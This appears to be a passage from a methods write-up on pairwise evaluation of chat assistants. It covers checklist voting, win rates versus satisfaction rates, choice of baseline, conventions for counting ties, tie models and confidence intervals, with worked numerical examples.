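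Seeing both replies can make quality differences much easier to detect. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes JudgmentBench, an experiment in which practising attorneys graded answers of three quality levels to 30 tasks. Their side-by-side choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 judge also agreed with the attorneys' orderings more when it compared answers in pairs than when it used the rubric. But in another study that *SoK* covers, on US exams, a pairwise judge with the rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

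### Voting on each item

A judge can also compare two replies on each point of a rubric. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to rank models whose benchmark scores are nearly equal. For each type of task, the rubric has four to six broad principles, such as correctness or clarity, with more specific checklist items attached. The judge, GPT-5.5, votes left, right or tie on every principle and item, and gives each vote a confidence between 0 and 1.

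The winner comes from a sum over the principles,

$$V = \sum_k c_k v_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the confidence and $v_k$ is −1 for a left vote, +1 for a right vote and 0 for a tie. The left reply wins if $V$ is negative and the right reply wins if it is positive. Suppose the left reply takes two principles with confidences of 0.4 and 0.3, and the right reply takes one with 0.9. The sum is +0.2, so the right reply wins despite having fewer votes.

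This sum doesn't include the votes on checklist items. The items direct the judge's attention to particular differences, and they become more specific as a knockout tournament proceeds. In one coding task, the first item was a vague one about whether a solution handled details of the specification that the tests didn't cover. One later item was whether the function rejected 3.0 as an integer.

An evaluator of chat assistants could adapt the method by having a judge vote on which reply better satisfies each WildBench checklist item, then adding up the votes. This would capture differences that counting satisfied items misses. For example, if one reply contains one overlong hotel review and the other contains ten, both fail the item on length, but the judge can vote for the first.

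The votes can't be converted into satisfaction rates, because a tie on an item could mean that both replies satisfy it or that neither does. Confidence doesn't measure the size of a difference either, since a judge can be certain that one reply is very slightly better. The order of the replies can also matter again, because the judge reads them together.

Chen and colleagues tested *SEAL* on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and tool use, so its value for open conversation is unknown. On each benchmark they ranked eight models and compared the result with a ranking from judging every possible pair. The two rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00. Scoring replies separately against a fixed rubric gave a correlation of only 0.10 on the coding benchmark but 0.95 on the multiple-choice one. The all-pairs ranking came from the same judge with the same voting instructions, so the high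 correlations show that the tournament closely matches that judge's ranking without judging every pair, but the judge could still be wrong.

### When the two measures point opposite ways

The win rate and the satisfaction rate can favour different assistants even when both are calculated from the same item marks. The invented example below has five conversations with ten checklist items each.

| Conversation | Items A satisfies | Items B satisfies | Winner |
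|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | B |
| Total | 32 of 50 | 37 of 50 | A, by 4 to 1 |

A wins 80% of the conversations but satisfies only 64% of the items, against 74% for B, because it wins four conversations by one item each and loses one by nine. The win rate shows which assistant is more likely to give the better reply in a randomly chosen conversation, and the satisfaction rate shows how much of a checklist each assistant fulfils on average.

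Satisfaction rates compare means, while the win rate depends on the median margin. A's mean margin over B is −1 item per conversation, but its median margin is +1. When there are no ties, an assistant wins more than half the conversations exactly when its median margin is positive.

Disagreements like this occur in real evaluations. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) re-examined 73,471 pairs of language systems that researchers had scored with automatic metrics such as ROUGE. It ranked the systems once by average score and once with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from how often it beats the others. The two methods ordered 9% of the pairs differently. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a point, so it wasn't just noise from small samples.

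Peyrard and colleagues recommend ranking systems by wins rather than by average score. A few extreme scores can swing an average, and when the two rankings disagree, trusting the average means believing that the better system does worse on most of the test. They also consider a system that is slightly worse on many easy requests but much better on a few hard ones. They argue that if the hard requests matter more, the test set should contain more of them.

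This argument is weaker for chat assistants. An extreme score on an automatic metric may be a quirk of the metric, but a reply that satisfies none of ten items is probably a real failure, such as a refusal to help with an ordinary request. These failures may be rare on the test because they are rare in use, and adding more of them would make the test less like real traffic. Many users would prefer B, which is never far behind, to an assistant that is useless one time in five. But the average gives an item in the fifth conversation the same weight as one in the first, which is doubtful if most items on the fifth checklist are unimportant. Somebody should therefore read the fifth conversation before choosing between A and B.

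### How often ties arise

Under count comparison, ties depend heavily on the length of the checklist. Suppose two equally good assistants each satisfy every item with probability $p$, independently of each other and of the other items. With $m$ items, the probability of a tie is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\left[\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}\right]^2,$$

because each term in brackets is the probability that one assistant satisfies exactly $k$ items, and a tie requires both to do so.

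| Checklist items | Ties if $p$ = 50% | Ties if $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 46% |
| 10 | 18% | 31% |
| 20 | 13% | 21% |

Longer checklists produce fewer ties, but the share of tied conversations falls slowly. Once a checklist is fairly long, making it four times longer roughly halves that share. Strong assistants tie more often because their scores are bunched near the maximum.

Real checklists probably produce more ties than this between assistants of similar quality, because an item that is easy for one assistant is usually easy for the other. If both assistants always satisfy five of ten items and have an even chance on each of the rest, only the remaining five items can separate their replies. The assistants then tie 25% of the time, as they would on a checklist of just those five.

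The marking rule also affects how often assistants tie. Half points for partly met items make ties less likely by raising the number of possible scores on an $m$-item checklist from $m+1$ to $2m+1$. Unequal item weights make exact ties rarer still. But an assistant that wins by half a point or by a small difference in weights may not have written a better reply.

A fine scale doesn't prevent ties if the judge uses only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 give an overall score from 0 to 100 to replies to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, without a checklist. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores.

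A tie between separate scores is weak evidence that two replies are equally good, because the judge can usually detect a difference when it sees both replies together. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies, both by scoring each reply separately and by comparing the two side by side. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the side-by-side verdicts tied in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference preferred one reply. The side-by-side judgement picked the preferred reply in 78.5% of those pairs.

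### Winning against a baseline is not winning against a rival

WB-Reward compares each tested model only with baseline models, so readers have to infer from the scores which of two tested models is better. Suh and colleagues instead compare every pair of assistants, and their results show that comparison through a baseline can understate the difference between two assistants. Besides the five main assistants, they trained two more against smaller and larger versions of SFTUser, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These two won 67.9% and 75.0% of the time against the untrained assistant, a gap of 7.1 points. When the two were compared directly, the one trained with the larger simulator won 61.5% of the time, 11.5 points more than an even result.

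The Bradley–Terry model predicts the result of a direct match between two assistants by dividing their odds of beating a common opponent, not by subtracting their win rates. A win rate of 75.0% means odds of 3 to 1, and 67.9% means odds of about 2.12 to 1. Dividing them gives 1.42 to 1, or a predicted win rate of 58.6%. This is just below the 95% interval for the direct match, 58.8% to 64.2%, but the two win rates used in the prediction are each uncertain by about 2.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

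The discrepancy grows as the baseline gets weaker. If two assistants beat a poor baseline 95% and 90% of the time, their win rates differ by only 5 percentage points, but the same calculation predicts that the better one would win 68% of their direct matches. When both beat the baseline in a conversation, each is credited with a win, regardless of which did better.

A baseline can even reverse the order. In this invented example, the baseline satisfies 5 items in every conversation.

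| Conversation | Baseline | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

X beats the baseline in 80% of the conversations and Y in only 60%, yet Y beats X in 60%.

Changing the baseline sometimes reverses the order of two models in WildBench's results. Against GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher than Claude 3 Opus (−16.6 to −20.4), but against Claude 3 Haiku, Opus led by 34.3 to 26.3. The 3.8-point gap might be due to chance, but a reader who saw scores for only one baseline would pick a different model depending on which baseline it was. WildBench averages over three baselines to reduce this problem. In its own test, however, the average correlated no better with Chatbot Arena ratings than the scores against Haiku alone (0.973 and 0.974, over 14 models).

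The best single baseline is usually a model of middling strength. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all possible pairs. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. The ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, versus 0.96 for the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B.

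A judge that chooses between replies directly can also have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences failed to form a consistent order on 4% to 8% of AlpacaEval's instructions, depending on which three models were compared. This happened most often when all three were similar in quality. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model produced a ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's than comparing each model with one baseline did.

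Choosing the winner of each conversation by counting satisfied checklist items can produce a circle across conversations, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens, for example, if A satisfies 3, 1 and 2 items in three conversations, B satisfies 2, 3 and 1, and C satisfies 1, 2 and 3. Each assistant then beats one of the others by two conversations to one, and if the three checklists are equally long, all three have the same satisfaction rate. A circle can't occur within a single conversation, because there the assistants are ranked by their counts.

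Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against ranking models through a shared opponent when there are three or fewer models or when a natural baseline exists. In the study by Suh and colleagues, comparing a trained assistant with the untrained one shows whether training helped. Comparing the trained assistants directly is more informative about which simulator trained the better one, and it requires no further marking once the checklist items have been marked.

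## What to do with ties

Evaluators use three conventions for counting ties in a win rate. *Half credit*, used in the tie-adjusted win rate, gives each assistant half a win for a tie. *Dropping ties* removes the tied conversations and divides an assistant's wins by the number that remain. *Counting ties as non-wins* keeps the tied conversations in the total but gives neither assistant any credit for them.

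Suppose assistant A wins 480 of 1,000 conversations against assistant B, ties 160 and loses 360. We write $W$, $T$ and $L$ for the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and $n$ for their total.

| Convention | Formula | A's rate | B's rate | Rate if wins equalled losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | $(W + T/2)/n$ | 56.0% | 44.0% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | $W/(W+L)$ | 57.1% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Tie as non-win | $W/n$ | 48.0% | 36.0% | 42% |

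The 48.0% estimates how often A's reply is strictly better. The 57.1% estimates how often A's reply is better when there is no tie. The 56.0% estimates how often A would win if a fair coin settled every tie.

Counting ties as non-wins is the easiest convention to misread. If A wins 48% of conversations, B wins 36% and 16% are ties, A's 48% looks like a narrow defeat, although A won a third more conversations than B. Readers should compare that rate with 42%, half the share of decisive conversations, but they can't calculate this figure without the tie share. The convention does little harm when ties are rare. For example, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses it to compare AI research agents by their benchmark scores, and only 4 of 168 pairs tie on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other.

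When ties are common, the win rate depends heavily on how they are counted. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with GPT-4o on overall quality, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. The model won 50.5% of the comparisons, tied 33.5% and lost 16.0%. Its win rate is 50.5% if ties count as losses, 67.3% if they count as half-wins, and 75.9% if they are excluded.

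With only two assistants, the one with more wins has the higher rate under all three conventions. With more than two, the convention can change the ranking. For example, X might beat a baseline in 30% of conversations and tie in 60%, while Y beats it in 62% and never ties. Counting each tie as half a win puts Y ahead, 62% to 60%, but dropping ties puts X ahead, 75% to 62%.

### Half credit and the net margin

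Since $T = n - W - L$, the half-credit rate can be rewritten as

$$\hat p = \frac{W + \tfrac12 T}{n} = \frac12 + \frac{W-L}{2n}.$$

In the example, A's net margin is 120 conversations, or 12% of the total. The half-credit rate is 50% plus half the net margin, or 56%, so either can be calculated from the other. Dropping ties divides the distance from 50% by the share of decisive conversations, so 6 points become 6/0.84, or 7.1.

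Counting each tie as half a win hides how often an assistant loses. An assistant that wins 56% of its conversations and loses 44% gets the same 56% rate as one that wins 12%, ties 88% and never loses. A user who switched to the first assistant would often get a worse reply than before, which would never happen with the second. Reports should therefore give the tie share next to the rate.

Statisticians have long counted ties this way. The Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another, compares every member of one group with every member of the other and gives half a point for a tie. Dividing the points by the number of pairs estimates

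$$P(X > Y) + \tfrac12 P(X = Y),$$

which *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* also explains with a coin toss. The half-credit rate is the matched version of this probability, because it compares two replies to the same conversation and never a reply to an easy request with a reply to a hard one. In both versions, a value of 50% shows that wins and losses balance, which can happen even if the two groups or assistants are quite different.

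Clinical researchers use several related measures. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines three of them:

- The *win ratio* is wins divided by losses, so it ignores ties. In the example it is 480/360, or 1.33.
- The *win odds* add half the ties to each side before dividing, which gives 560/440, or 1.27. They are the odds form of the half-credit rate.
- The *net benefit* is the share of wins minus the share of losses, here 12 percentage points.

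*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* illustrates the difference with TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve treatment. Its patient comparisons produced 11,348 wins for the treatment, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio is 1.48 and the win odds are 1.28, which correspond to win rates of 59.8% with ties excluded and 56.0% with half credit for ties. The half-credit rate is the same as assistant A's, even though 38% of the trial's comparisons were ties and only 16% of A's were.

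The paper concludes that ignoring ties overestimates the effect of treatment. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads the win ratio as the benefit to a typical patient, but the win ratio still correctly describes how the untied comparisons split between wins and losses.

A rate of 56% is a modest advantage by clinical standards. According to *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, it corresponds to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between group means if the data are normally distributed. A difference of that size is conventionally considered small. The conversion assumes separate groups, so it is only a rough guide for matched replies.

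### The size changes, but the evidence hardly does

The *sign test* asks whether wins and losses are too unequal to be due to chance, and it drops ties. If the two assistants were equally likely to win a decisive conversation, the number of wins would behave like the number of heads in $W+L$ coin tosses. For large samples, this gives the test statistic

$$z = \frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}} = \frac{120}{\sqrt{840}} \approx 4.14.$$

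When ties count as half a win, the win rate is 6 points from 50%. Dividing that by the standard error, which is 1.44 points after accounting for ties, gives 4.18. Under either convention, a gap this large would occur about three times in 100,000 if the assistants were equal.

The two statistics are close because both depend on $W-L$. They differ only in that the sign test uses the random variation expected from equal assistants, while the half-credit calculation uses the variation in the data. If the half-credit variation were also calculated assuming equal assistants, the two statistics would be identical.

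The convention therefore affects the reported size of a difference much more than its significance. The next table varies only the number of ties, keeping the 480 wins and 360 losses.

| Ties | Half credit | Ties dropped | Sign test $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 4.1 |
| 160 | 56.0% | 57.1% | 4.1 |
| 840 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 4.1 |
| 9,160 | 50.6% | 57.1% | 4.1 |

We can be just as certain that A is better in the last row as in the first, but in the last row the two assistants tie in 92% of conversations, so few users would notice a change. Counting each tie as half a win reflects this, while excluding ties gives the same win rate in every row.

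The choice of convention can change published margins considerably. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied all three conventions to pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and measured how far each pair's win rate was from 50%. At the 10th percentile, where the models are closely matched, the distance was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half credit and 9.3 with ties counted against one of the models. Lee calculates that detecting these differences takes 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively.

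The increase to 300 is probably too large. Lee's figures grow with the inverse square of the margin, which is correct only if the votes vary as much as before, but giving ties half credit reduces the variation as well as the margin. With a tie share of 21%, collecting 186 decisive votes takes about 235 votes in total, and those 235 provide roughly the same evidence whether we drop the ties or give them half credit.

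### Models that give ties their own parameter

In the Bradley–Terry model, an assistant of strength $\pi_i$ beats one of strength $\pi_j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, which leaves no probability for a tie. Researchers usually count each tie as half a win for each assistant, as Chiang and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena. Some also fit a model that predicts ties directly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), for instance, ranks language models both ways.

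Two such models are more than fifty years old. In the model of Rao and Kupper (1967), the judge perceives the difference between two competitors with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold $\eta$. With $\nu = e^{\eta} \ge 1$, the probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

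Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

Here $\nu$ can be any positive number. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, which corresponds to $\nu = 1$ in Rao and Kupper's model and to $\nu$ approaching 0 in Davidson's. Agresti (1992) notes that both papers illustrated their models with data from the same experiment, published in 1958.

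In the example of 480 wins, 160 ties and 360 losses for A, A is 1.33 times as strong as B under Davidson's model. This equals the win ratio because the model's ratio of win probability to loss probability is always $\pi_A/\pi_B$. The tie parameter is $160/\sqrt{480 \times 360}$, or 0.385. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A is 1.28 times as strong as B, which is close to the win odds of 1.27, and $\nu$ is 1.39.

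Both models fit the three counts exactly, but this is no evidence for either, because each has two adjustable parameters and two assistants give only two independent proportions. The models make testable predictions when several pairs share one tie parameter. With the values above, both predict about 16% ties between equally strong assistants. If one assistant is nine times as strong as the other, Davidson's model predicts 10% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 6%.

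*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) tested both models on Chatbot Arena votes and found errors of more than 10% in fitting the ties. Apparently one parameter can't describe how often every pair of chatbots ties. A separate parameter for each pair would fit better, but 150 chatbots form 11,175 pairs, which is too many to estimate reliably.

Their *factored tie model* is a compromise that builds each pair's threshold from a short list of numbers for each chatbot:

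$$\eta_{ij} = g_i\cdot\phi_j + g_j\cdot\phi_i.$$

The lists $g_i$ are estimated from the data and the lists $\phi_i$ are fixed in advance, so with lists of length $k$ the model has only $k$ tie parameters per chatbot. Ameli and colleagues report that the model reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

The factored model is useful for a large leaderboard. For a comparison of two assistants, it would replace three counts with two parameters without making it any clearer how much a tie should count.

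### What a tie means

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both assume that ties become more likely as two competitors get closer in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether this is true of chat assistants. It examines three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, covering text chat (106,000 votes), search (24,000) and images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

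Arena leaderboards use rating systems such as Elo, which treat a draw as evidence that the two models are closer in strength than their ratings suggest. After a draw, the higher-rated model therefore loses points and the lower-rated one gains some. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

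Skipping the rating updates for draws improved the predictions of all four rating systems tested, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, even though the predictions were still tested on draws. The absolute gains were small. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data.

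To find out where draws come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. This makes sense, because any decent assistant can answer a simple factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and the correct answers will all look alike. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often draws occurred, except that they were slightly less common among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps.

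Lee, by contrast, found more ties between closely matched models. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for the most closely matched pairs, and the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. The results may differ because Lee's pairs were more unequal. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of the decisive votes, and a clear gap leaves less room for ties. Lee also measured each pair's margin directly, while Tang and colleagues used the difference between two overall ratings. The tie rate probably depends on both the request and how closely matched the assistants are.

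These problems don't make half credit wrong for a fixed comparison of two assistants. A rating system uses each draw to revise its estimates of two strengths, and those estimates get worse if draws reveal little about strength. A half-credit rate only summarises the results on a given set of conversations, and the formula with the net margin holds whatever caused the ties.

The findings do affect how far the rate applies to other conversations. If an evaluator added 1,000 easy conversations to the example and the assistants tied on all of them, A's half-credit rate would fall from 56% to 53%, while the rate without ties would stay at 57.1%. The 53% figure describes what users experience better if they ask that many easy questions. For someone who wants to know which assistant handles demanding requests better, the easy conversations only make the difference look smaller. Because WildBench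 leaves out easy requests, its win rates are probably further from 50% than the rates the same assistants would achieve in everyday use.

Two assistants that tie on a checklist each get half a win, whether both satisfy every item or neither satisfies any, so readers need the satisfaction rates to distinguish these cases.

### People and judges call ties at different rates

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked people and two language models which of two hotel or restaurant booking systems would leave the user more satisfied. Two people rated each of the 175 pairs of dialogues. People chose "About the same" in 22% of their ratings, while GPT-5-mini called a tie in 7.4% of the pairs and Gemma 4 in 0.6% (one pair).

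Ties account for much of the disagreement between people and judges. People and judges gave the same verdict 59.0% of the time with ties included and 76.3% of the time when neither had called a tie. Two people agreed with each other even less often, 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% without them.

Judges sometimes call ties more often than this. In the comparisons by Zou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 called ties on overall quality in 22.5% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the opponent, and human experts did so in 25.2% to 35.2%. For fluency alone, GPT-5.2 called ties in 55% to 70% of cases and the experts in 59% to 74%. The tie rate depends on the judge, the question the judge is asked, and the replies being compared.

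Half credit allows a fairer comparison between a judge that rarely calls ties and a person who often does. Suppose people would have called 160 ties, but the judge picks a winner each time and is equally likely to choose either assistant. The expected result is 560 wins and 440 losses for A, so A's half-credit rate stays at 56%. The rate with ties dropped would fall from 57.1% to 56%, and the rate with ties as non-wins would rise from 48% to 56%.

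The forced choices add noise, which lowers the sign test's $z$ from 4.14 to 3.79. The argument also depends on those choices splitting evenly between the two assistants. If the judge chose the longer reply in every close case and that reply was always A's, A's win rate would rise to 64%.

Judges can also call too many ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, wrote 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair reached the same correct conclusion, but one omitted or weakened a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The weaker answers had citation-style formatting, and Zhao and colleagues gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore the formatting.

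Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie 28.5% of the time when told to put correctness first. Under the strictest instructions, which the researchers intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in only 2.0% of its verdicts and called a tie in nearly all the rest. Counting each tie as half a win would give a win rate of about 51%, although people saw a clear difference in most pairs. Dropping the ties would give a win rate close to 100%, based on only a handful of verdicts.

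Zhao and colleagues classify ties by how people judge the same pair of answers. A tie is correct if the answers are equivalent and reasonable if people can't choose between them, but it hides a real difference if people reliably prefer one. These cases look the same in a tie count, so somebody has to read a sample of the tied pairs.

### Ties made by rule

Some ties come from the evaluator's rules rather than from a judge finding two replies equally good. The most common source is judging each pair in both orders, since a judge that prefers whichever reply comes first will choose A once and B once. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, averages the two outcomes, so each model gets half a win when the judge's choice changes with the order. A model that wins in one order and ties in the other gets 0.75.

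A reversal is weak evidence that two replies are equally good, because it shows that the judge's preference for a position outweighed any difference in quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards reversals but keeps ordinary ties in the total as non-wins. If half of the 160 ties in the example were reversals, this method would give A a win rate of 480/920, or 52.2%, which differs from the rate under each of the three conventions.

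*LaoBench* also records a tie if the judge's output is unreadable twice in a row. This rule is meant to avoid favouring either model, but it pulls every win rate towards 50%. If 5% of verdicts were unreadable, a win rate of 60% would become 59.5%.

Judges tend to favour long replies, so WildBench records a tie when the reply judged slightly better is more than $K$ characters longer than the other. A verdict of "much better" stands regardless of length. Lin and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 100 to 1,000 and chose 500, which gave the highest correlation with human judgements. Setting $K$ to infinity switches the rule off. Leaderboard users can choose their own value, and a smaller one suits people who like concise replies.

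In the WildBench tests, the length rule raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.976 with three baselines and $K$ at 500. But a length rule can matter much more in a comparison of two assistants if one writes longer replies. Suppose that 100 of A's 480 wins and 20 of B's 360 were slight wins with a much longer reply. The rule would turn these into ties, leaving A with 380 wins, 280 ties and 340 losses. A's half-credit rate would drop from 56% to 52%, and the sign test's $z$ from 4.1 to 1.5, which is too low to rule out chance.

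## The Wald confidence interval for a win rate with ties

The confidence intervals given so far for win rates extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate and are called *Wald intervals*. The textbook formula covers two outcomes, success and failure, but comparisons of chat assistants can also end in ties. Suh and colleagues include a version for ties in an appendix. Their formula is short because counting a tie as half a win gives every conversation a numeric score, so the win rate is an ordinary average and the standard error of an average applies.

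### The derivation

Let $X_i$ be assistant A's score in conversation $i$: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The half-credit rate $\hat p = (W + \tfrac12 T)/n$ is the mean of these scores.

How much the mean would vary from sample to sample depends on how much the single scores vary. The variance of the scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. A win contributes 1 to the sum of squares, a tie contributes 0.25 and a loss contributes nothing, so

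$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(X) = \frac{W + 0.25\,T}{n} - \hat p^{\,2}.$$

If the conversations are independent, averaging $n$ scores divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(X)}{n}}.$$

The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\operatorname{SE}(\hat p)$.

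Here is the calculation for the earlier example, in which A wins 480 conversations, ties 160 and loses 360.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (480 + 80) / 1,000 | 0.56 |
| Mean squared score | (480 + 40) / 1,000 | 0.52 |
| Variance of a score | 0.52 − 0.56² | 0.2064 |
| Standard error | √(0.2064 / 1,000) | 0.0144 |
| Half-width | 1.96 × 0.0144 | 0.028 |

A's win rate is 56.0% ± 2.8 points, or 53.2% to 58.8%. B's is 44.0% ± 2.8 points, because swapping the assistants changes each score s to 1 − s, which leaves the spread unchanged.

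The same method works for any scoring scale, including the five verdicts of WB-Reward. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model evaluations in general, but divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the variance. This widens the interval by 0.05% with 1,000 conversations and by 1.7% with 30.

### Other forms of the variance

Papers and software write the variance in several ways. Let $p_W$, $p_T$ and $p_L$ be the shares of wins, ties and losses. Suh and colleagues also give the form

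$$p_W(1-p_W) + \tfrac14\,p_T(1-p_T) - p_W\,p_T.$$

The first two terms are the variances of the win and tie counts, with each tie worth half a win. The last term is negative because a conversation can't end in both a win and a tie, so samples with more wins tend to have fewer ties.

A simpler form follows from writing $W + \tfrac14 T$ as $(W + \tfrac12 T) - \tfrac14 T$ and dividing by $n$:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(X) = \hat p(1-\hat p) - \tfrac14\,p_T.$$

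This is the ordinary binomial variance minus a quarter of the tie share. In the example it is 0.2464 − 0.04.

The third form uses the net margin. Since $\hat p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_W - p_L)$, the win rate has a quarter of the variance of the net margin:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(X) = \tfrac14\left[\,p_W + p_L - (p_W - p_L)^2\right].$$

In the example, the variance is (0.84 − 0.0144)/4, which is again 0.2064. The interval for A's net margin of 12 points is twice as wide, at 12 ± 5.6 points. Medical statisticians also use this third form for a different problem, and it lets evaluators use several intervals that work better in small samples.

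### Why ties narrow the interval

The binomial formula for a proportion, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, holds only when every score is 0 or 1. A tie scores 0.5, which is closer to the example's mean of 0.56 than a win or a loss is, so ties add little to the spread and the formula makes the interval too wide. In the example, it gives a half-width of 3.1 points instead of 2.8.

The difference is exactly the variance that settling each tie with a fair coin toss would add. The tosses would leave the expected win rate unchanged, but each tie would become a random 0 or 1, with a variance of one quarter. The binomial formula measures the uncertainty of that procedure, including the noise from the tosses. Counting each tie as half a win replaces each toss with its average and so avoids the noise.

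At a given win rate, the Wald interval gets narrower relative to the binomial interval as the share of ties grows. With 1,000 conversations and a win rate of 56%, its half-width is 2.4 percentage points if 40% of the conversations tie and 1.3 points if 80% do. The binomial half-width is 3.1 points regardless of the share of ties.

The narrower interval doesn't make two assistants easier to tell apart, because ties also pull the win rate towards 50%. An evaluator who drops the ties should use the binomial formula with the number of decisive conversations, here 840, which gives 57.1% ± 3.3 points.

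Miller points out that the Llama 3 technical report used the binomial formula for all its standard errors, even for scores that can take fractional values. For a half-credit win rate, this formula makes the interval too wide. Readers can still trust a difference that the interval shows to be significant, but they may dismiss a real difference that the correct interval would have shown.

### Recovering an unpublished tie share

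The variance depends on the tie share, so a reader who knows the win rate, the half-width and the number of conversations can solve for it. If $h$ is the half-width of a 95% interval, written as a proportion, then

$$p_T = 4\left[\hat p(1-\hat p) - n\left(\frac{h}{1.96}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Suh and colleagues report half-widths for their WildBench win rates but not the share of ties. For the assistant trained with SFTUSER against the untrained assistant, they report a win rate of 68.4% ± 2.6 points from 1,024 conversations. The binomial variance is 0.2161, and the variance implied by the half-width is 0.1802. Four times the difference is 0.144, so about 14% of the conversations were ties.

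The published half-width is rounded, so the true one could be anywhere from 2.55 to 2.65 points. A half-width of 2.55 gives a tie share of 17%, and 2.65 gives 12%. The table shows the calculation for three pairs. The last two columns give each assistant's estimated rate of outright wins, which is its win rate minus half the tie share.

| Comparison | Published win rate | Implied ties | Implied wins | Implied losses |
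|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFTUSER against Initial | 68.4% ± 2.6 | 12–17% | 60–63% | 23–26% |
| RPUSER1 against Initial | 55.4% ± 2.7 | 18–24% | 43–46% | 33–36% |
| RPUSER3 against RPUSER2 | 51.0% ± 2.8 | 13–19% | 41–44% | 39–42% |

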